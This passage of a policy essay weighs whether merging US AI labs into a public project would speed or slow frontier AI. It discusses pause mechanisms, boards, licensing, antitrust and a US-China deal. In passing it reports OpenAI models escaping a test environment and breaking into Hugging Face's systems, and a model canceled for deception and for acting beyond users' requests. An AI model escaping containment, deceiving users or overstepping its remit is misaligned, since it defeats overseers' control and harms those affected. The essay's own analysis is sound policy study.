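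Even without China, the project could have a longer lead than a merged American lab. Its members make the machines and many of the components needed for advanced chips, and they would agree not to supply countries that broke the rules. But if China were one of those countries, it would face a single alliance that controlled both superintelligence and the chips needed to catch up. By the logic of *The Manhattan Trap*, this would give China a stronger motive to attack than an American lab alone would.

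A member could also cheat by running a secret national effort. The draft treaty requires permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the largest run known to Epoch AI. A run that size needs a data center large enough for satellites to see. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, and companies now use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. The limit would also have to keep falling. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, then after two years a run of about 1.25×10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁷ does now. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough for superintelligence.

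Forethought's author favors the project only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. The plan aims for at least a short monopoly and doesn't depend on a permanent one, because the author thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Inspectors would not have to prevent every secret effort. If one began a year behind the project, they would have roughly a year to find it, less any time the project spent paused.

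## Whether a public lab able to slow down would do so

A lead gives a public lab time to pause, but people in government still have to decide to use it. Premise 5 is that they would when safety required it. In the earlier example, merging was worth doing only if a lab with a 12-month lead paused for more than five months. If the lab would pause for either its whole lead or not at all, merging is therefore worth doing only if the chance of a pause exceeds 5/12, or about 42%.

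### Why a single lab might find it easier to stop

A single lab can pause with one decision. Suppose four companies must all agree before any will pause, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all four agree only 24% of the time, while a single lab that is equally willing pauses 70% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because the companies would see many of the same warning signs and watch one another. But if the person in charge of a single lab refuses, nobody slows down, whereas one or two of the four companies might slow down alone.

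A president could order a public lab to stop the same day, without a new law or a court case. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government lab could adopt one list of conditions for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would gain by ignoring them. It could also finish studying a worrying result before training its next model.

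The lab would have no investors waiting for returns, either. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's needs its sales to keep growing, and a long pause could ruin it. A public lab would have similar bills, but taxes could cover them. Congress might not be more patient than investors, though. It would have to renew the budget every year, and some members would call a paused lab a waste of money. The lab could respond by using its chips for safety research and for running existing models while frontier training is paused.

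### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Economic theory gives another reason to expect a lab without competitors to move slowly. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared the reward for an invention under monopoly and under competition. A monopolist gains less from a better product than a newcomer would, because the product replaces profit the monopolist already earns. If a single lab earns $100 billion a year from its current models and a better model would earn $150 billion, the lab gains only $50 billion a year by building it, while a newcomer that took over the market with that model would gain the full $150 billion.

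Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that his result can reverse when a newcomer might make the invention first. Suppose that a rival with the better model would earn $60 billion and leave the lab with $40 billion. The lab then gains $110 billion by building that model first, compared with $60 billion for the rival, so it has more reason to hurry. A Chinese lab a few months behind could be such a newcomer.

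Arrow's argument also weakens when the new profit would be much larger than the old. If superhuman AI would earn $2 trillion a year, giving up $100 billion of existing profit reduces the lab's gain by only 5%. The argument doesn't apply to a lab that has dropped its products, which is the kind that most worries the critics, because it has no profit to replace. A government that wants AI for military strength wouldn't be protecting sales either. At most, the argument implies that a public lab with customers would upgrade its ordinary services less often. It gives little reason to expect a pause just before superhuman AI.

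### Why the lab might keep going

Davidson and Hadshar warn that a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. One reason is that if China caught up during a pause, everyone would know which officials had ordered it, whereas nobody could prove that a pause had prevented a disaster.

The people building the system would also have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, since a close race justifies a larger budget and fewer delays. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that a separate office estimate that progress. Outsiders can misjudge it even without a motive to exaggerate. In January 2025, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model caused talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in US technology shares. Later analysis suggested that anyone could have predicted R1's performance by extending existing trends.

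The lab's director could stop its teams from racing each other, but governments sometimes want competition. In 1952 the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. A government that thought its AI lab had become slow might also found a second one.

Officials may also know or care less about the danger than the companies' leaders do. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought this was reason enough to oppose a national project in the near future, predicting that Trump would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the risks. Other readers disagreed. Appointing a technical expert might not solve the problem, because many AI experts have thought little about losing control of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts.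 Those who knew the concepts tended to be more worried.

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to correct a bad decision. Competing labs have the expertise and motive to expose one another's failures, and Davidson and Hadshar expect this check to disappear under a single project. They also argue that if the government closed four of the five leading labs at random, researchers would be less likely to find evidence for a pause, such as convincing proof that ordinary training leads AI to scheme. A commenter replied that competition had not made the labs safer so far, and that the labs had shared little safety research of practical use.

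The two sides of that exchange later moved closer together. The skeptic had seen several companies release models that lied to users, and customers use them anyway. Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed that this was discouraging and had become more worried about racing. But they doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better, though a well-designed one under responsible leaders might do far better. They still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

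### What earlier public projects did

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early Manhattan Project. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left that December because he thought the project had lost its purpose, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that its staff had never worked harder than in the months after the German surrender.

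Some scientists objected from inside the project, but they had no power to stop it. A government committee on nuclear policy consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they could only give advice. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombings.

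The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a project can outlast the rival that justified it, but weaker evidence about how a government would treat dangerous AI. The United States was still fighting Japan, so officials could expect a delay to lead to more deaths. The project's leaders also had little fear of losing control of the weapon. They had considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere and judged the risk tiny. Leaders who thought their AI system might escape control would have a much stronger reason to stop.

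The Human Genome Project shows that a public project can speed up when a rival appears. It began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. That autumn the public project moved its finish date to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft's due date up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its work complete in April 2003.

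The first eight years give some support to the case for consolidation, because the public project had no serious rival and kept to its schedule. But a single competitor made it hurry within months and put a rough version ahead of a finished one. Much faster sequencing machines arrived at about the same time and explain some of the acceleration. The public scientists also feared that Celera would restrict access to its data, so hurrying served their mission. Because their haste endangered nobody, the case can't show whether they would have held back from a dangerous race. The project was also a consortium of laboratories in several countries, so nobody could have set its pace with a single order.

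NASA paused crewed flights for safety in the middle of the race to the moon. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, it flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the Apollo spacecraft. It still landed people on the moon in July 1969, within the deadline President Kennedy had set. Chessen and Martell chose Apollo as their model mainly for its openness, but this pause is an equally good reason to use it. The precedent is limited, though. NASA kept flying rockets without crews, and it paused crewed flights because three people had died, whereas the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might not leave anyone the chance to learn from it.

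The US government has also paused federally funded research without waiting for a disaster. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017. No foreign government was visibly racing to do the same experiments, so the pause had few political drawbacks.

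These cases suggest that a public AI lab would be most likely to pause after a frightening incident in its own systems, and less likely to pause because of a forecast. Being ahead would probably not be enough alone to make it pause.

### The US government in late 2026

A public lab created now would answer to President Trump. On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and argued that winning would help deal with the risks. This is almost the reverse of premise 5, because supporters of consolidation value a lead for letting the lab slow down, whereas Trump treated the lead itself as protection.

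Trump rejected other limits on AI that month. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that his administration also planned to press other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

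On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Consulting these groups would not in itself enable the force to stop a training run, but a president might take a warning from the director of national intelligence more seriously than one from a company or a university.

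Trump's tone softened in November. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards but did not want rules that would leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that, days before that speech, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. Such controls could lengthen the American lead, but they don't show that the government would use it to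 slow down.

The US government has long treated technological superiority as a matter of national security. It might restrict a use of AI that carries large risks and brings little advantage, but it would probably not slow frontier research as a whole without an international agreement that also bound China. If so, premise 5 depends on diplomacy as well as on who controls the lab.

The prospects for such an agreement are mixed. Trump did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because he thought it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI. The dialogue is far from a treaty, but a frightening incident might give officials on both sides a reason to use it.

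Most of Trump's statements concerned rules for private companies. He might be more willing to halt a lab that he controlled, especially after a classified briefing on something it had built. His position also shifted noticeably in two months, and another president will take office in January 2029. Even so, the chance of a long pause under the current administration is probably no higher than 42% unless a serious incident comes first. The same reluctance makes this government less likely to force private companies to slow down.

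### Designs that would make a pause more likely

One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought outsiders could do little to influence whether a president created a national project. They might have more influence over its design, which the president would probably delegate to less senior officials with more time to listen. A founding law could make a pause less dependent on the attitudes of whoever was in office.

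The law could begin by ranking safety above speed and defining success as something other than arriving first. Chessen and Martell's program, for instance, would aim for practical results in education, health care, government services and cyber defense. A lab with such goals would still have achievements to report while it paused its frontier training. Officials under pressure could still reinterpret a general statement of priorities, so rules about particular decisions would be more useful.

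Hastings-Woodhouse worked out such rules after interviewing experts, without taking a position on whether to centralize. Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list written in advance. Higher thresholds on the same scale would require the lab to stop, and they would be far enough above the reporting thresholds to give leaders time to prepare. Nobody yet has a complete set of thresholds, or tests good enough to detect when each one is crossed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks clear evidence that such tests can't be ready in time should also trigger a pause.

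The most important rule would require a supermajority of the board to approve the lab's progress at several checkpoints: before and after pre-training, before the lab uses a model internally, and before anyone gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power. The technical teams would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If too few board members voted to continue, the lab would stay where it was, so a pause would not depend on anyone having the political courage to order one. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

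In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. A designated colleague would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the lab's risk and compliance teams within an hour, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this system, but an unjustified halt would delay the lab by only a few hours.

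The plan would also cap how much the lab's own AI could accelerate its research. If AI made research 30 times as fast, human reviewers might have to do at least 30 times as much checking in the same time. The cap would apply after the critical threshold, when a lab with pooled chips could otherwise extend its lead fastest. It would be an unusually direct answer to the critics, provided the lab could measure the acceleration accurately and nobody raised the cap when a rival was close to catching up.

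Whether a public lab would slow down depends on the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority over technical safety, while leaving diplomacy and military strategy to others. The closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members can make binding rules for nuclear power plants. The board that oversees the government's nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. The president appoints the members of both nuclear bodies, with the Senate's approval.

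A supermajority rule protects a pause only if the members are independent. Suppose a board has five members, a step needs four votes, and each member has a 60% chance of voting for a risky step. If they vote independently, the board approves the step 34% of the time, compared with 68% under a simple majority. If the president replaces two of them with people certain to vote yes, the chance of approval under the supermajority rule rises to 65%, almost as high as it was for the original board under a simple majority.

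This danger has precedents. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said the president had given no cause. That January, Trump had also removed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an inspector general could scrutinize how the lab handles risk. Congress could try to restrict dismissals, but the president might ignore the restriction or challenge it in court, and the lab could keep training models until judges ruled.

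A pause is more secure when people outside the president's control would notice a breach or could prevent one. The law could require the lab to publish its thresholds, so that members of Congress and outside researchers would know what should trigger a halt. It could also require congressional approval to override the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national laboratory develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including chips that refuse to run prohibited computations. One group of researchers thinks it could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months. If the United States paused, officials would follow prepared plans to tell China, offer evidence of the danger and start treaty talks. China might then be able to verify the pause, which would give the United States a better chance of getting China to pause too.

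Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any of the designs they have seen would hold once a lab had enormous power. Congress would have the most influence before it approved the merger and the money, so it would need to pass these rules first. But the president could veto them, and a president who opposed strict rules for private companies would have to accept stricter ones for his own lab.

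## Whether competing companies can choose their own pace

A public lab that pauses reluctantly could still be safer than companies that can't pause at all. In the earlier example, merging brings the critical threshold six months closer, and each month after the threshold counts twice as much as a month before it. The public lab then breaks even if it pauses three months longer than the companies would have. Premise 6, that competing companies cannot slow down as a public lab can, therefore depends on how many months companies can pause, alone or together.

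### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that "intense competitive pressure" keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for managing the pace of frontier AI development as a whole, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the full text, reported 1,224 signatures by the next day.

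Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was notably absent. Nearly a quarter of the signers listed in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

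These people know the pressure firsthand, but they also have a reason to emphasize it, because a company that can't slow down alone can't be blamed for continuing. They also disagreed about the remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, would rather have the labs design pacing themselves before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

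Anthropic had made a similar request on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were suspicious of the timing, pointing out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier. A promise to pause if everyone else does also requires no action until everyone else agrees.

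A change in Anthropic's policy is stronger evidence that competition matters. The company had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

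OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a different position in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also said that competition shapes OpenAI's research, which concentrates on automating AI research because the company sees no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI had already tried one voluntary slowdown by then, and he hoped such slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety rules.

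### What OpenAI's delays cost

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in response, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. On August 7 it slowed development of an upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. In September it canceled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

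| What OpenAI delayed | Length of the delay |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18, with no restart date |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on September 3, 27 days after the slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then canceled |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. By a rough estimate from METR's time-horizon trend, stopping completely for two weeks would leave a lab's models handling tasks about 8% shorter than they otherwise would, and stopping for 27 days about 16% shorter. OpenAI's actual loss was probably smaller, because smaller training runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported in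 August that other research and OpenAI's products also continued.

The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher peaked in mid-August at the highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to a September report by Fortune (2026). Researchers may have run many small experiments while the large ones were on hold, so this peak doesn't prove that the pause was harmless. But OpenAI clearly did not stop working. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety.

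The new safeguards may delay research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a lab had that overhead on all its research compute, it would have a sixth less for everything else. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a one-time delay of just over a month and a half. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way.

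It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from OpenAI's pause. Anthropic did not join it, having said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, so customers don't seem to have left OpenAI in large numbers. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that demand was so high after Astra came out that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI has since said that the pause hurt it competitively, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it was arguing for shared rules at the time, which gave it a reason to say so.

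Competition can also push a company to slow down, because companies compete for researchers as well as customers. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would also have left without a pause.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is in some ways better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to release within weeks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). But the announcement was also useful publicity, since it came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers also had other new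 models to use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released three that month. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

Canceling a release doesn't necessarily slow the research behind it. By September 8, five days after Astra came out, OpenAI had revealed a stronger unreleased model that had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The pauses in training therefore matter more to the dispute over speed than the canceled release does.

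In 2026, a company with close rivals slowed down on its own, which contradicts the strongest version of premise 6. But the slowdown lasted only weeks and came only after a frightening incident. To break even, the public lab in the example must pause for three and a half months if the leading company would pause for two weeks, or four months if the company would pause for a month. Supporters of consolidation can easily accept both figures. A much longer pause by the companies would be a bigger problem for them, but it would require something to hold several companies back at once.

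### Approval for larger training runs

The US government slowed two competitors in the summer of 2026 without merging them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Because officials restrained both companies, neither could take full advantage of the other's delay. But the officials acted with few published rules, and they delayed releases rather than training.

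Under a licensing system, a company planning a training run above some limit would report it in advance, present evidence that its safeguards were adequate, and wait for permission to start. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory conditions for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national requirements that would apply only to the few best-funded labs, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

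Choosing the limit is the hard part. Regulators can check computing power fairly easily, but better algorithms keep reducing how much of it a dangerous model needs. OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with a safety check at each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge whether a model has reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. It has not yet said where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the check. Capability limits are also hard to enforce because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until much of its training is over, so a regulator would need to inspect the model during training and be ready to stop the run partway.

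The companies' support for such rules may also weaken once lawmakers propose specific terms. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. Both statements could be true if they refer to different drafts. The executive order of June 2026 rejects licensing, so this route would need Congress or a change of policy.

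### Limits on automated AI research

A limit on training runs could miss much of the acceleration if AI agents doing research are the source. Regulators could instead restrict how much of the research AI does, or how much it speeds up a lab. The cap Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a public lab would also work for several companies if someone could measure the acceleration at each.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers be required to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the process. They would also need tools to catch agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. These measures don't limit the pace of development, but nobody could enforce a limit without the information they provide.

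Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a simpler rule in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that power would spread out. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, and offered the rule to those who do. His argument overstates the rule's effect, because a competitor could use the best model to overtake the lab that built it, which would advance the frontier. The former leader could then use its own model for frontier research and try to retake the lead. The rule would probably slow the leader and bring the field closer together, which is associated with less safety in the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

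Any limit of this kind needs inspectors inside the companies. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows that when a company cooperates, outsiders can estimate how fast research is accelerating, though the redactions limit what anyone else can check. Favaro and Clark think AI is much harder to monitor than earlier weapons. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continues could take the lead.

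### Agreements among the companies and antitrust law

The companies could also agree on a pace without waiting for a regulator. On September 3, 2026, the chief sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate it jointly and outsiders would verify it. The lawmakers still wanted government rules, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. About a week later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult.

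Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by racing while the others wait. Verification reduces the temptation to cheat. If auditors would discover a secret training run within a month, a cheater could gain about a month before the others resumed. That might not be worth the damage to its reputation, unless the companies were so close to the critical threshold that a month could decide the race. An agreement to slow down would also have to cover nearly every competitor. If only OpenAI and Anthropic signed, they could pause only until Google DeepMind or another outsider caught up.

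Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, as OpenAI's Geoff Penington noted when he signed "Pacing the Frontier". US law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was unsafe. A pact to delay training differs in some respects, because the companies would still compete on price and on existing models, but their lawyers would hesitate to rely on that difference.

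Companies face less antitrust risk if each decides for itself to follow a public standard. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman would use to nationalize the companies, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and protects the participants against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. But if the AI companies need this protection, their agreement depends on the same president who might not be willing to slow a public lab.

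### A deal between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies to pause can last only until foreign developers catch up, which could take four to nine months on current estimates. A longer pause requires a deal with China, however many labs the United States has.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for such a deal, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, "multiple companies across multiple countries" would improve their systems slowly and safely instead of racing in secret, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said AI companies should disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The most dangerous stage of development might then take about a decade instead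 of a year. The plan keeps several companies partly to avoid concentrating power.

If both governments kept to a deal like this, consolidation would lose most of its advantage in controlling the pace of development, because a lead matters less when rivals are slowing down too. A merged lab would still be easier to inspect, since it would have fewer managers and perhaps fewer sites. But several companies would give each government more experts with a reason to report cheating by the other companies.

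Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to accepting a treaty on the pace of AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That month, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), made a similar argument for China. It warned that a developer that slows down while behind will never catch up, and that international standards would fix the leaders' position in law. It recommended that China keep its own pace. This is one commentator's opinion, not Beijing's policy, but the concern it raises is a problem for any treaty.

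The terms of an agreement between the United States and China could partly address this problem. An equal slowdown would keep the follower behind, while a ceiling on capability would let the follower catch up as the leader waits. A ceiling should therefore appeal more to China and less to the United States. American officials might still accept one if they feared losing control of AI more than losing their lead. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought a commitment by these two countries would be enough to begin with, because many others would follow.

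### Whether strict rules amount to central control

A regulator that could stop every large training run would hold a great deal of power. A reader made this point to Davidson and Hadshar, saying that sufficiently strict regulation is centralization. If the president who controls the regulator would also control the public lab, there may seem to be little reason to prefer one over the other.

The objection is right about some of the dangers. An agency with inspectors in every lab would know the companies' secrets, and a president could use it to approve a friendly company's training runs and delay its rivals'. Approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one already came close to running part of OpenAI's business. But a regulator that can refuse a training run has less power than an owner of the finished system, because it can't direct what the model does. The company can also object publicly, as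 Anthropic did over Fable 5, or go to court. A public lab's managers would have much less freedom to oppose their owner. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the labs now largely write their own rules.

Keeping several companies creates a problem when a pause ends. If a regulator holds them all below the same limit for six months, the weaker companies catch up, and all of them may have reached the limit by the time the regulator lifts it. They would then race, and none would have much of a lead to use for safety work. The regulator would have to raise the limit in small steps and keep control until well after the critical threshold. A public lab would not have this problem domestically.

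The two arrangements also differ in what happens if the government fails to use its power. In the earlier example, the regulated companies could pause together for up to eight months, and the public lab could pause for up to twelve. The scores below are relative to a leading company that pauses alone for two months.

| Arrangement | Government imposes the longest possible pause | Nobody pauses |
|---|---|---|
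| Several regulated companies | +12 | −4 |
| One public lab | +14 | −10 |

If the government is equally likely to impose the pause in both cases, regulation does better on average unless that chance is above 75%. Supporters of consolidation can reply that the chances aren't equal, since a president can stop one lab with a single order, while a regulator faces lawsuits, lobbyists and several companies' excuses. If the regulator had a 30% chance of imposing the pause, the public lab would need a 45% chance to match it. The exact numbers depend on the example's invented values, but a failure is worse with the public lab because it has pooled the companies' chips. If it ignored its own safety rules, it would go on faster than the companies, which would continue at their old speed if a regulator failed.

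## Which premises advocates and critics rely on

Most advocates and critics of consolidation rely on only some of the six premises, three of which support the worry about speed and three the reply that a public lab could slow down. Several support or oppose consolidation for reasons that have little to do with pace.

### How the main arguments compare

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed prediction of a national project in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the "slowdown ending" of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US government closes the AI projects of five trailing companies and gives their chips to the leading company. A short proposal posted online for discussion would ban private companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a new government agency. The congressional commission of 2024, Schneier and Sanders,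 and Ackerman each want a larger public role for their own reasons.

The critics include Davidson and Hadshar, John Wentworth, and a reader who answered the online proposal. Another critic is Xavier O'Rourke, a reader of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* who argued that research speed depends on thousands of small management decisions. An article in the trade publication OODA Loop makes the free-market case that nationalizing AI infrastructure would stifle innovation.

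| Argument | Would the change speed AI up? | Is speed good or bad? | Could the lab slow down? | Does the conclusion stand if the lab never slows down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Good, because it creates a lead | Yes, if its leaders choose to | Yes, because of security and the chain of command |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes | Good, because it restores a lead | It does so before consolidation, but not at the end | It is a forecast, so it recommends nothing |
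| Online proposal for one agency | Yes | Good, if the agency fears rivals less | Yes | Mostly no |
| Commission of 2024 | Yes, with public money | Good, since speed is the aim | Not part of the plan | Yes |
| Schneier and Sanders | No | Bad, because it wastes resources | Yes, by limiting training | Yes |
| Ackerman | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Yes |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Unclear | Depends on how the lab uses its lead | Doubtful | Yes |
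| Reply to the online proposal | Yes, with public money | Bad | Less likely than the companies | Yes, and it gets stronger |
| Wentworth | No, it would slow AI down a lot | Bad, as Davidson and Hadshar read him | It would be slow anyway | Yes |
| O'Rourke | Probably not | Takes no side | Makes no difference | Yes |
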